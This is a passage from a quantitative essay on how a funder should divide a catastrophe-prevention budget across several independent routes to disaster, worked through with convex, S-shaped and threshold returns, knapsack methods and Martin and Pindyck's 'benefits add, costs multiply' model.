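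In the present model, if one route leads to catastrophe, nobody is left to benefit from having blocked another. Other dangers therefore lower the value of blocking a route instead of raising it. The result that applies depends on what a funder counts as a catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck's model is probably the better guide for a severe cyberattack that damages the economy, while the product of pass probabilities is probably better for human extinction.

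Both models imply that a funder can't evaluate these projects one at a time. A funder who does may approve too many projects when catastrophes leave survivors, and may reject a worthwhile set of projects when catastrophes leave none.

### Convex returns without a threshold

A sharp threshold isn't necessary for concentration to win. Suppose the blocking curve is F = x^a, with a above 1, and an effort of 1 is certain to block the route. The pass probability is

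s(x) = 1 − q + qx^a

for efforts between 0 and 1. Whether the logarithm of this curve is convex depends on the test derived earlier, s'' × s > (s')². The two derivatives are

s' = qax^(a − 1)

s'' = qa(a − 1)x^(a − 2)

Substituting them into the test and dividing both sides by qax^(a − 2) gives

(a − 1)(1 − q + qx^a) > qax^a

which simplifies to

x^a < (a − 1)(1 − q)/q

When q = 1, the right-hand side is zero and no positive effort satisfies the condition, which is why convex returns alone didn't make concentration better than the even split. The right-hand side is also zero when a = 1, so concentration is never better under constant returns, whatever the firing probability. When a is above 1 and q is below 1, the log-convex region starts at zero effort and widens as q falls. It covers the whole curve once q is at or below (a − 1)/a, which is 0.5 for a = 2.

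The table shows why q matters so much. It gives the percentage increase in a route's pass probability from an extra 0.1 of effort, with a = 2.

| Effort rises | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1 | 1% | 9% | Unlimited |
| From 0.3 to 0.4 | 6% | 35% | 78% |
| From 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 21% | 23% |

In all three columns, the first 0.1 of effort gives the same one percent chance of stopping a route that would otherwise fire. At q = 1, this raises the pass probability from 0 to 0.01. If the route already has a 50 percent chance of being harmless, the same effort only raises the pass probability from 0.5 to 0.505. The first units of work then add very little in proportional terms, and a funder does better to use them to finish blocking another route.

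The lower the firing probability q, the closer the total risk is to the sum of the routes' separate risks. If two routes each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for example, the chance that both would fire is only one in 10,000, so the total is almost exactly the sum. Minimizing the total risk is then almost the same as maximizing the sum of the blocking probabilities. When the goal is to maximize that sum, convex returns favor putting everything into one project.

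### Where the best plan changes

Two routes with a = 2 and a budget of 1 are enough to find the point at which an even split becomes better than spending everything on one route. If the funder spends everything on one route, that route is certain to pass and the other passes with probability 1 − q, so the survival probability is 1 − q.

With an even split, each route gets 0.5 and has a blocking probability of 0.25. Its pass probability is 1 − q + 0.25q, or 1 − 0.75q, so the survival probability is (1 − 0.75q)².

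| Firing probability q | Even split | Everything on one route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.106 | 0.100 |

The two plans are equally good when

1 − q = (1 − 0.75q)² = 1 − 1.5q + 0.5625q²

Subtracting 1 − 1.5q from both sides leaves 0.5q = 0.5625q², so q = 8/9, or about 0.889. Concentration is better when q is below this value, and the even split is better when q is above it.

No other division of the budget beats both of these. If one route gets x and the other gets 1 − x, let u = x(1 − x). The survival probability works out to

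S = (1 − q) − 2q(1 − q)u + q²u²

This is a parabola in u that opens upward, so its highest point in the range is at one end, either u = 0, where one route gets everything, or u = 0.25, where the split is even.

The crossover moves closer to 1 as returns become more convex. It is about 0.70 for a = 1.5, 0.89 for a = 2 and 0.98 for a = 3. As a grows, F = x^a approaches a threshold at x = 1, and with such a threshold concentration is better for every q between 0 and 1.

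A funder who makes only small adjustments could miss the better plan. At q = 0.85, the even split gives a survival probability of 0.131. Moving money from one route to the other lowers this probability until the split is about 77 to 23, where it is 0.1275. Moving more money raises it again, to 0.15 when one route has all the money. The same pattern holds for every q between 0.8 and 8/9.

The usual rule of equalizing marginal returns doesn't help here. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a post on the EA Forum, uses that rule to describe how policymakers should divide a budget among risks, but its model assumes that returns diminish and that the best plan spends something on every risk. Both assumptions can fail when returns are convex. At q = 0.5, the even split equalizes the two routes' marginal returns but is the worst way to spend the whole budget.

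All-or-nothing plans can also be best in Martin and Pindyck's model, even when society can choose how far to reduce each risk. Under one cost function they consider, reducing a risk in two steps costs as much as doing it all at once. Barring ties, society should then partly avert at most one catastrophe and either fully avert or ignore each of the others. But partial work on every catastrophe is best if the first bit of reduction costs almost nothing and the last bit is prohibitively expensive, so the case for spreading effort again depends on small efforts being good value.

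With more than two routes, comparing only the two extremes can miss other options, such as partly funding three routes out of five.

### Is it reckless to leave routes open?

Deliberately leaving three routes to catastrophe open sounds reckless. In the threshold example with q = 0.2, the chance of disaster is still 49 percent, and the funder could have spent some of the money on those routes.

An even split would have given the three routes 12 of the 20 units, or 4 each. Each route needs 10, so this would have blocked none of them. It would also have taken those 12 units from the two routes that the funder could block, raising the chance of disaster to 67 percent.

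In this case the concentrated plan is at least as safe as the even split, whatever the probabilities are. The even split blocks no routes, so humanity survives under it only if all five are harmless, and then humanity would also survive under the concentrated plan.

Without a threshold, a neglected route does lose something. In the earlier example with two routes, a = 2 and a budget of 1, moving from concentration to an even split at q = 0.5 raises the neglected route's pass probability from 0.5 to 0.625. But it lowers the other route's from 1 to 0.625, a much bigger loss. At q = 0.9, the neglected route's pass probability rises from 0.1 to 0.325, while the other's falls from 1 to 0.325. The proportional gain slightly outweighs the proportional loss, so the objection is correct in this case, though the survival probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.106.

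The objection is much stronger when returns diminish. On the square-root curve, ignoring one of two routes lowered the survival probability by about a quarter from the best achievable, even though each route had only a 40 percent chance of firing. Leaving a route open on that curve is reckless because a modest amount of money would have made it much safer.

The objection also has force if the funder is wrong about the threshold, or if an adversary can see which routes are open and choose one. A 49 percent chance of disaster is also a good reason to look for more money. Another 10 units would add 0.128 to the survival probability, and a total of 30 more would remove the remaining risk. None of this justifies spreading 20 units over five routes that each need 10.

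People may still be too drawn to the even split. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, participants divided money among three risks more evenly than was optimal. On a measure of evenness where an equal split scores 1.10, their allocations averaged 1.03 and the optimal ones 0.83. The measure seems to use allocations averaged over participants, which would make individual choices look more even than they were. The experiments also used constant returns, so they don't show how people would respond to a threshold.

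Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, found a related bias toward fixing the weakest point. Suppose success requires two independent events, with chances of 20 and 40 percent. Raising the 20 percent chance to 35 or the 40 percent chance to 70 would give the same overall chance of success, 14 percent. Yet people preferred to improve the less likely event, even when the alternative was to raise the other one to 74 percent, for an overall chance of 14.8 percent. The bias appeared across nine experiments with 3,653 participants, including a sample of managers.

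A funder with this habit could block two routes, then start moving money to the other three because they are now the weakest points. But the participants were responding to improvements in the weaker event, and spending below a threshold produces no improvement. The mistake is therefore most likely when a funder wrongly believes that a small grant makes an open route safer.

Presenting the choice differently may help. Lewis and colleagues found the bias when people were deciding which part of an existing risk to improve, but not when the same decision was presented as a choice between two complete lotteries. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* similarly recommends showing decision makers whole budgets, each labeled with its effect on total risk. For the five routes at q = 0.2, the labels would be a 49 percent chance of catastrophe for blocking two routes and 67 percent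 for the even split.

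## S-shaped returns and the number of routes to fund

If there are five routes and a funder can't afford to block them all, the best plan may be to do most of the work needed to block three of them and none on the other two. This is a middle option between spreading the money evenly and blocking a few routes completely. The number of routes to fund depends on how much effort on a route gives the best value for money.

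Returns are S-shaped when they increase at small investments and decrease at large ones. *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions* (Agrali and Geunes, 2009) gives advertising as an example. A tiny campaign goes unnoticed, and a huge one mostly reaches people who have already seen it. Safety work could plausibly follow the same pattern if a team has to build its tools before it gets any results and the last few ways around a safeguard are the hardest to close.

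Because the pass probabilities multiply, the relevant curve is the logarithm of the pass probability, ln s. This curve can be S-shaped even when the blocking curve F is not. For example, if F = x² and the chance of firing is 90 percent, F is convex up to full blocking, but ln s is convex only up to an effort of one third and concave beyond it. The method below therefore works for many convex blocking curves as well as S-shaped ones.

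### The efficient funding level

Define the benefit of spending x on a route as

g(x) = ln s(x) − ln s(0)

The benefit is zero at zero effort. A benefit of 0.69, which is ln 2, means that the work has doubled the route's pass probability. For n identical routes,

S = s(0)ⁿ × e^(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ))

so the best plan is the one with the largest total benefit.

On a plot of g against effort x, a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve has slope g(x)/x, the average benefit per unit of effort. On an S-shaped curve, this average rises and then falls. It peaks where a line from the origin just touches the curve from above. The effort at that point is the *efficient funding level*, L. Rao found the same kind of quantity for a learner, 1.26 units of practice per skill.

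The rule for identical routes then has two parts:

- If B/n is at least L, fund all the routes evenly.
- If B/n is below L, consider giving equal shares to m routes and nothing to the rest, and choose the m with the largest total benefit, m × g(B/m).

The second part takes little searching. If each funded route gets y = B/m, the total benefit is B × g(y)/y, which is the budget times the average benefit per unit. The funder therefore wants y near the peak of g(y)/y, at y = L. Since m must be a whole number, only B/L rounded down and B/L rounded up can be best, as long as both lie between 1 and n.

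### Five routes with squared returns

Suppose there are five routes, each with a 90 percent chance of firing, and F = x² up to full blocking at an effort of 1. Then s(x) = 0.1 + 0.9x², and g(x) = ln(1 + 9x²). The line from the origin touches the curve where the slope of g equals its average:

18x/(1 + 9x²) = ln(1 + 9x²)/x

The solution is x ≈ 0.66, so a route gives the best value when the funder does about two thirds of the work needed to block it for certain.

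With a budget of 2, B/L is about 3.03, so the best number of routes to fund is either three or four. With a budget of 4, an even split across all five routes gives each 0.8, above the efficient level, so the funder should fund all five.

| Routes funded | Effort on each, B = 2 | Survival probability, B = 2 | Survival probability, B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.00125 | 0.010 |
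| 4 | 0.500 | 0.00112 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.00086 | 0.141 |

(At B = 4, funding two or three routes leaves money over, because no route can use more than 1.)

At B = 2, the best plan is neither the even split nor full blocking. If the funder fully blocks two routes with one unit of effort each, the first two thirds of a unit on each route raise its pass probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and the last third raises it to 1. Taking the last third back from both routes divides the survival probability by four. Spending that effort on another, unfunded route raises its pass probability from 0.1 to 0.5, which multiplies the survival probability by five, for a net gain of 25%.

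The even split spreads effort too thinly. Each route gets 0.4, which raises its pass probability from 0.1 to only 0.244. Dropping two routes returns them to 0.1 and divides the chance of passing all five by about 6, but raising the other three from 0.244 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 8.6.

As in the two-route case, testing small changes would not reveal the better plan. Changing two routes from 0.4 each to 0.45 and 0.35 lowers the product of their pass probabilities from 0.0595 to 0.0593, but dropping two routes raises survival by 45 percent. The log-concavity test did not settle this case.

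Survival is very unlikely under every plan at B = 2. The best plan raises the survival probability by less than 0.0004 over the even split, whereas doubling the budget to 4 multiplies the best achievable survival probability by more than 100.

### Why the rule works

The proof uses a *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the original one. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) explains how to construct it for an S-shaped curve. It is a straight line from the starting point to the point where the line touches the curve, and then the curve itself. In ĝ, the envelope of g, the line starts at the origin and touches the curve at L.

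Take any way of dividing the budget. Since g never lies above ĝ, the plan's total benefit is at most the sum of the ĝ(xᵢ). Since ĝ is concave and the average effort is B/n, Jensen's inequality puts that sum at no more than n × ĝ(B/n). Together,

g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ) ≤ n × ĝ(B/n)

If B/n is at least L, the envelope equals the curve at B/n, so the right-hand side is n × g(B/n). The even split achieves this value, so no other plan can do better.

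If B/n is below L, the same inequality sets a ceiling on total benefit. The envelope is a straight line in this range, so the ceiling is B × g(L)/L, the budget times the highest possible average benefit per unit spent. When B is an exact multiple of L, splitting it equally among B/L routes reaches the ceiling. In the example, L is just under two thirds, so a budget of 2 is almost exactly three times L. Funding three routes equally falls short of the ceiling by about one part in 7,000, so no plan, however uneven, could do noticeably better.

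Whole numbers can cause a larger shortfall, but its size is limited. Udell and Boyd cite a theorem of theirs that bounds the error from using the envelope in place of the true curves. With a single budget constraint, the error is at most the largest gap between one curve and its envelope. If the routes are identical, a funder can stay within this bound by giving L to as many routes as possible and putting whatever is left into one more, because only that last route can fall below the envelope. For the squared curve at q = 0.9, the largest gap is about 0.18 in g, so this plan always gives at least 83 percent of the survival probability at the ceiling. Someone who knows roughly where L is can therefore do fairly well without further optimization.

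### How the number changes with the budget and the risk

For the same five routes, comparing m × g(B/m) across all budgets gives the following plan.

| Budget | Routes to fund | Effort on each funded route |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.94 | 1 | Up to 0.94 |
| 0.94 to 1.62 | 2 | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| 1.62 to 2.29 | 3 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| 2.29 to 2.96 | 4 | 0.57 to 0.74 |
| Above 2.96 | 5 | 0.59 or more |

The even split becomes the best plan at a budget of 2.96, below the 3.30 (five times 0.66) at which the proof guarantees it. At B = 3, an even split gives each of the five routes 0.6, which is less than the efficient level L, but the survival probability is 0.0137, compared with 0.0135 for four routes at 0.75 each. Falling a little short of L on every route does less harm than exceeding it on four and leaving the fifth unfunded.

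The table also implies that a growing budget can mean cuts for existing programs. As the budget passes 1.62, a third route joins the first two, and the effort on each of those two should drop from 0.81 to 0.54. A funder who can't easily move staff and equipment between routes might reasonably wait longer before adding a route, or add it only when a large amount of new money arrives.

Thayer Watkins of San José State University applies the same rule to a firm that divides its labor among identical plants. The firm chooses the number of plants n to maximize n × f(L/n), where L is its total labor and f gives the output of one plant. Doubling both labor and plants doubles output, so the firm has constant returns even though a single plant doesn't. Similarly, the total benefit of safety work grows roughly in proportion to the budget while there are still routes to add. Since benefit is the logarithm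 of survival probability, each extra unit of budget multiplies that probability by a roughly constant factor, about 11 in this example. Survival probability rises from 0.0001 at B = 1 to 0.00125 at B = 2 and 0.0137 at B = 3. The factor starts to fall once all five routes are above the efficient level and there are no more to add. The last unit, from 4 to 5, multiplies survival probability by only 7, but it increases that probability by far more in absolute terms than all the earlier units combined.

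The efficient level L also depends heavily on the firing probability q. With squared returns, L is 0.99 at q = 0.8, 0.66 at q = 0.9, 0.45 at q = 0.95 and 0.20 at q = 0.99. Early work counts for more on routes that are more likely to fire, so the funder can spread the money more thinly. As q approaches 1, L approaches zero, as in the earlier result for power curves.

At firing probabilities below about 0.8, the line from the origin reaches the curve only at full blocking, so L is 1. With q = 0.5 and a budget of 2, blocking two of the five routes gives a survival probability of 0.125. Spending 0.667 on each of three routes gives 0.094, and splitting the budget evenly across all five gives 0.066. With a budget of 4, the even split still does worse, giving 0.37 compared with 0.5 for blocking four routes. The argument for stopping at two thirds of the work therefore applies only to routes that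 are very likely to fire.

### When one route should get less than the others

The rule assumes that all the funded routes get the same amount. Srivastava and Bullo (2011) state this in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization* as a general result for identical S-shaped curves, but it has exceptions.

Srivastava and Bullo's paper is about a person with limited hours to watch video from many surveillance cameras. The chance of judging a feed correctly is an S-shaped function of the time spent on it, and the aim is to maximize total performance across the feeds. They start with a single task and suppose that each unit of time carries a penalty. As the penalty rises, the best amount of time to spend falls gradually, then drops to zero at a critical value. Similarly, if each unit of effort in the example carried a penalty measured in g, the best effort on a route would fall smoothly to 0.66 as the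 penalty rose, then drop to zero.

For many identical tasks, they conclude that the best plan divides the total time T equally among m of them and gives none to the rest, with m chosen to maximize m × f(T/m). The proof relies on the claim that every funded task must be on the concave part of its curve. That would be correct if the operator could change the time on one task alone, but the total is fixed, so adding time to one task takes it from another. Their combined curvature therefore matters, and one task can be on the convex part if the other's curve bends downward sharply enough to compensate.

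Suppose two tasks each have returns f(t) = 1 − e^(−t⁵), an S-shaped curve that switches from convex to concave at about t = 0.956, and there are 1.9 units of time to divide between them. Spending 0.95 on each task gives a total return of 1.0775, and spending everything on one gives almost exactly 1. Splitting the time into 1.1 and 0.8 gives 1.0796, which is higher than both.

That improvement is tiny, but it can be larger when there is a hard limit on how much effort a route can use. Suppose two routes have squared returns, each has a 20 percent chance of firing, and the budget is 1.5 units. Spending one unit to fully block one route and ignoring the other gives a survival probability of 0.8. Splitting the budget evenly gives 0.833. Fully blocking one route and spending the remaining 0.5 on the other gives 0.85. Under the equal-shares rule, the funder would either waste half a unit or leave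 both routes only partly blocked.

An S-shaped curve can have the same slope at two different amounts, one before its steepest point and one after it. Watkins therefore makes a similar unjustified inference about the firm in arguing that every plant must have the same amount of labor because the last worker must be equally productive in each.

Under the corrected rule, the funded routes get equal shares, except that one may get less. The battlefield argument shows that at most one funded route can be on the convex part. Routes on the concave part must all get the same amount, because otherwise money would do more good on a route that had less. So for each m, the funder should also check plans in which m − 1 routes get equal amounts and one gets a smaller remainder.

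This fits a pattern that Udell and Boyd found in an auction example. A bidder with a limited budget bids on 36 goods, and the expected profit on each is an S-shaped function of the bid. In the solution, nearly every bid is either at the bottom of its range or on the concave part of the curve. They explain that the convex part offers the best value for money, so it generally makes sense to use all of it or none.

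For the five routes with q = 0.9, the exception never applies, and the budget table above gives the true optimum. With squared returns, two routes that share a fixed amount should split it either equally or as unequally as possible. The unequal option would mean fully blocking some routes and giving the remainder to one more, but at this firing probability an equal split among the same routes always does better.

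*Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives* (Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis, 2022) handles the exception by assuming more about the curve. Its motivating problem is U.S. congressional redistricting. The chance that a district elects a Black representative is an S-shaped function of the Black share of its voters. The problem is how to distribute a fixed number of Black voters among districts to maximize the expected number of Black representatives.

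They assume that the curve is *antisymmetric*, meaning that it looks the same after half a turn around its midpoint. Points equally far above and below the midpoint then have the same slope and opposite curvature. If two districts sit at such a pair of points, moving them farther apart or closer together doesn't change their combined return, because one gains what the other loses. An uneven pair can therefore tie with another plan, but it can't be strictly better than every other plan the way 1.1 and 0.8 were.

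Under this assumption they prove that an even split is best whenever the budget is large enough to give every item at least the tangent amount, the equivalent of L. With a smaller budget, the best plan is one of three. Two are equal splits, with the number of funded items rounded down or up. The third funds as many items as possible to the maximum and puts the remainder into one more, the kind of plan that won in the two-route example with q = 0.2. A revised version of *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives* credits Srivastava and Bullo with the simpler equal-shares rule and doesn't mention the exceptions.

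The curve g generally isn't antisymmetric, so this theorem doesn't carry over directly to catastrophe routes. For the squared curve at q = 0.9, g changes from convex to concave at an effort of one third, where it is 0.69. Antisymmetry would require g to reach twice that, 1.39, at an effort of two thirds, but it reaches 1.61. The result for large budgets still holds because the envelope proof doesn't use symmetry. Below the efficient level, it is safest to check both the equal splits and the plans with one smaller share.

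### The logistic success curve

The best-known S-shaped curve in discussions of AI risk comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a dialogue between Coral, a security expert, and Amber, who has invested in a startup that makes trading drones and whose boss doesn't take security seriously. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds of failure against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to zero. For a project that starts with a 15 percent chance, looking for ways to reach 30 or 80 percent could make a lot of sense.

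On this curve, each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Effort that improves the odds fivefold would add four in a million to the Topaz project's chance of success, but would raise the other project's chance from 15 percent to 47 percent. Coral therefore recommends triage, giving up on what can't be saved. That is good advice when the projects are alternatives, as they are here, because Amber could support a different drone company and one secure product would be enough.

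This advice can fail for catastrophe routes because they are not alternatives. Suppose survival required both the hopeless Topaz project and the 15 percent project to succeed. Improving Topaz's odds fivefold would make joint success almost five times as likely, while improving the other project's odds fivefold would make it only 3.1 times as likely. The extra effort should therefore go to Topaz, although joint success would remain extremely unlikely either way.

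The reason is that the logistic curve is log-concave. If s is the chance of success and each unit of effort adds 1 to the logit, the slope of s is s(1 − s), so the proportional gain from further effort is

s'(x)/s(x) = 1 − s(x)

The logistic curve is S-shaped, with a long flat stretch at the bottom, but its logarithm has diminishing returns everywhere. The slope of the logarithm is proportional to the remaining chance of failure, which falls as effort grows. For identical routes on a pure logistic curve, splitting effort evenly is best at every budget.

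The flat stretch matters much more if a route might never fire. Suppose two routes each start at a logit of −10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 against. In the second row of the table, each route also has a 50 percent chance of never firing, so its pass probability is 0.5 plus half the logistic value.

| | Even split, B = 10 | One route only, B = 10 | Even split, B = 20 | One route only, B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
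| Pure logistic | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.250 | 0.00005 |
| 50 percent chance of never firing | 0.253 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.500 |

On the pure curve, splitting 10 units evenly is about twice as good as concentrating them on one route, but it is much worse when each route has an even chance of being harmless. As with squared returns, that chance makes early work less valuable. The first five units on a route multiply its pass probability by almost 150 on the pure curve. When the route has an even chance of being harmless, they raise it only from 0.500 to 0.503, and the next five raise it to 0.75.

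With 20 units the funder can bring both routes to a logit of zero, and the even split is best again. It becomes best at a budget a little above 19. Coral's triage is therefore right for a poor funder whose neglected route might turn out to be harmless, but wrong for one with enough money to get both routes past the flat part of the curve.

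## Choosing which routes to block when they differ

So far every route has been equally dangerous and expensive to block, so the funder only had to decide how many to block. Now suppose route i has its own firing probability qᵢ and threshold Tᵢ. With a budget of 10, should a funder block one dangerous route that costs 10, or two milder ones that cost 5 each?

As before, blocking route i multiplies the survival probability S by 1/(1 − qᵢ). On a logarithmic scale these gains add up, so each route has a fixed value:

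vᵢ = −ln(1 − qᵢ)

Of all the sets of routes whose thresholds add up to no more than B, the best plan blocks the one with the largest total value. Finding that set is a *knapsack problem*, named after a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit. Each item has a value and a weight, and the hiker takes all of it or none.

The value v rises faster than the firing probability. It is 0.105 for a route with a 10 percent chance of firing and 2.303 for one with a 90 percent chance. Blocking one 90 percent route is therefore worth as much as blocking about 22 of the 10 percent routes, although it is only nine times as likely to fire as each of them.

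### One dangerous route or two milder ones

Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three routes.

| Route | Firing probability q | Cost | Value v | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.916 | 0.092 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.357 | 0.071 |
| C | 0.4 | 5 | 0.511 | 0.102 |

Blocking A leaves B and C open and gives a survival probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, compared with 0.4 if B and C are blocked and A is left open. A funder who adds up firing probabilities will still block B and C, because 0.3 + 0.4 is more than 0.6.

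Adding the probabilities double-counts the 12 percent chance that B and C both fire, when either alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one fires is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58, slightly less than the 0.6 for A.

As noted earlier, adding is nearly right when every route is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. When Elga presented the experiments on existential risks on the EA Forum, a commenter argued that 10 percent is low enough for this, and Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. The same small improvement in the chance of survival does 10 percent more good on a risk with a 90 percent chance of survival than on one with a 99 percent chance. If the first risk has an 80 percent chance of survival instead, the improvement does about 24 percent more good there.

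The same is true of blocking whole routes. If every q is at most 0.1, v is at most 5.4 percent larger than q, so adding probabilities can pick the wrong set only when the totals for the two sets are within about 5 percent of each other. Adding is therefore safe for people who put each AI risk at a few percent, but not for those who share Soares's pessimism.

### Why the best value for money can be the wrong choice

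In this example, ranking the routes by value per unit of cost and working down the list, buying whatever still fits, fails even with the correct values. Route C ranks first, at 0.102 per unit. Buying it leaves 5 units, which isn't enough for A, so the funder buys B and ends up with a survival probability of 0.4 instead of 0.42.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose one route has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and costs 1 unit to block, while another has a 60 percent chance and costs 10. Blocking the cheap route gives slightly better value per unit spent. But a funder with 10 units who blocks it first can't afford to block the other, so 9 units go unused and the survival probability is 0.4. Blocking the expensive route instead would raise it to 0.9.

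The ranking would be right if routes were divisible, so that spending half the cost of a route gave half its value. The funder could then block C and spend the other 5 units on half of A, raising A's pass probability from 0.4 to 0.63 and the survival probability to 0.443. Thresholds rule out this plan, but no feasible plan can exceed its survival probability. Blocking A comes within about 5 percent of that figure, so a funder who had checked no other plan would know there was little left to gain.

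Srivastava and Bullo give a standard repair for the ranking. It leaves out any route that needs more than the whole budget, then selects routes in ranked order until one doesn't fit in what remains. It compares the total value of the routes selected so far with the value of the route that didn't fit, and keeps whichever is higher. In the three-route example, this means comparing C with A, and A has the higher value. The repair also picks the right route in the example where the simple ranking wasted 9 units.

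The repaired method always achieves at least half the best possible total value. The routes chosen so far and the one that didn't fit offer the most value per unit of effort, and blocking them all would take more effort than is available. Their combined value is therefore at least as high as that of any feasible plan, so the more valuable of the two options, the chosen routes or the one that didn't fit, has at least half the value of the best plan.

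But a guarantee of half the best plan's value on a logarithmic scale is weak. If the best plan multiplies the survival probability by 100, the repaired method is only guaranteed to multiply it by 10.

Often a simple rule is enough. If all routes cost the same to block, the funder should block the most dangerous ones, and if all are equally dangerous, the cheapest. When each route's value is small compared with the total the budget can buy, the simple ranking is nearly optimal, because it falls short of the best possible total by less than the value of one route. The ranking can do badly when blocking a single route would take up much of the budget, which seems likely if it requires something like an international treaty.

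### How hard is the calculation?

Agrali and Geunes proved that dividing a budget among activities with S-shaped returns is *NP-hard*. Roughly, this means that a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly, for any number of activities, could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems that are thought to have no quick solution. The problem is also NP-hard when returns have thresholds, because it then includes the ordinary knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

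Udell and Boyd's short proof for a broader class of problems shows where the difficulty comes from. The convex function x(x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and negative in between. Suppose we maximize a sum of these functions, with each variable between 0 and 1, while satisfying some equations. The total can reach zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1, so solving the problem reveals whether any list of yes-or-no choices satisfies the equations. A single equation could ask whether blocking some set of routes would use exactly the whole budget. Small adjustments to a near miss can't be relied on to find the answer, because a set that misses the budget by one unit may have no routes in common with a set that meets it.

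This hardly matters when there are few routes. Five routes have 32 possible sets, and 20 have about a million, which a laptop can check in seconds. Larger problems are usually manageable too. Jooken, Leyman and De Causmaecker note in *A New Class of Hard Problem Instances for the 0-1 Knapsack Problem* that existing algorithms quickly solve cases with thousands of variables.

If costs are whole numbers, the funder can also use a simple method that avoids checking every set. The funder makes a table of the best value achievable with each budget from 0 to B, starting with no routes and adding them one at a time. For each new route i and each budget b, the new entry is either the old entry for b or the new route's value plus the old entry for b − Tᵢ, whichever is larger. With 20 routes and a budget of 1,000, this takes about 20,000 steps. Agrali and Geunes provide an algorithm for S-shaped returns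 when effort comes in whole units. Its running time also depends on both the number of activities and the size of the numbers.

When the curves are S-shaped, we must also decide how much to spend on each funded route. Routes with different curves have different efficient funding levels, so equal shares are no longer right. But Udell and Boyd report that their method finds approximate solutions very quickly on problems of interest, and a single budget is about the simplest constraint possible.

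The main difficulty for a funder is estimating the inputs to the calculation. In the three-route example, blocking A is the right choice only if A's firing probability is above 0.58, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points. But a wrong choice this close to the threshold reduces the survival probability only slightly. If A's true firing probability were 0.55, a funder who blocked A would get a survival probability of 0.42, instead of the 0.45 from blocking B and C.

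### Routes that are almost certain to fire

The choice becomes clearer as A gets more dangerous. The table keeps B and C as they were and changes only A's firing probability.

| Firing probability of A | Block A | Block B and C | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

As q approaches 1, the value −ln(1 − q) grows without limit, so a route that is certain to fire comes before any combination of uncertain ones, as long as the funder can afford to block it. If several routes are certain to fire, they all come first, and dividing the remaining money among the uncertain routes is a smaller knapsack problem.

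Now suppose A costs 11 to block and the budget is still 10. If A is certain to fire, blocking B and C gains nothing. If A's firing probability is 0.99, blocking B and C is still the best use of the budget, but it raises the survival probability by only about 0.006. One more unit of budget would raise the best achievable survival probability from 0.01 to 0.42. A funder in this position should put most of its effort into raising that extra unit or making A cheaper to block.

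This argument depends on the claim that A is nearly certain to fire. Lowering that estimate from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the estimated value of blocking B and C ten times as large, and it might be hard to tell from the evidence which figure is right.

### When benefits add and costs multiply

With a fixed budget, a route's value v doesn't depend on which other routes the funder blocks, but it does in the problem Martin and Pindyck study. In their problem, a society chooses how much to spend on prevention, gives up consumption to fund this, and survives any catastrophe it fails to prevent.

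The earlier example, in which the best plan is to avert one of two catastrophes, is easy to check by hand. Welfare in each of two periods, now and later, is −1 divided by consumption, which starts at 1. Each catastrophe halves later consumption, and averting it reduces consumption by 35 percent in both periods.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
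| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting the second catastrophe raises later consumption by about 0.1 but lowers present consumption by more than 0.2. Society would give up 60 percent of its consumption to avert both, less than twice the 40 percent it would give up to avert one.

The full model has any number of catastrophes, which strike at random and can strike repeatedly. Each has a benefit b and a cost k, both measured in utility. The cost k is the proportional loss of utility from paying to avert the catastrophe, and b is the proportional loss from paying the most that society would be willing to pay. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximizes

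V = (1 + sum of the b's) / (product of the (1 + k)'s)

Martin and Pindyck summarize this as "benefits add, costs multiply". Averting one more catastrophe is worthwhile only if its ratio b/k is greater than 1 plus the total benefit of averting those society has already chosen to avert, so each project that goes ahead raises the ratio the next one needs.

They illustrate the consequences with three catastrophes. The first has b = 1 and k = 0.5, and the other two each have b = 0.6 and k = 0.25.

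| Catastrophes averted | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 (or 3) | 1.28 |
| 1 and 2 (or 1 and 3) | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.37 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the first. A government that proceeds one step at a time would therefore start with the first, add the second, and stop, because adding the third would lower V. But the best plan averts only the second and third. Once society is averting those two, the hurdle is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, which is higher than the first catastrophe's ratio of 2.

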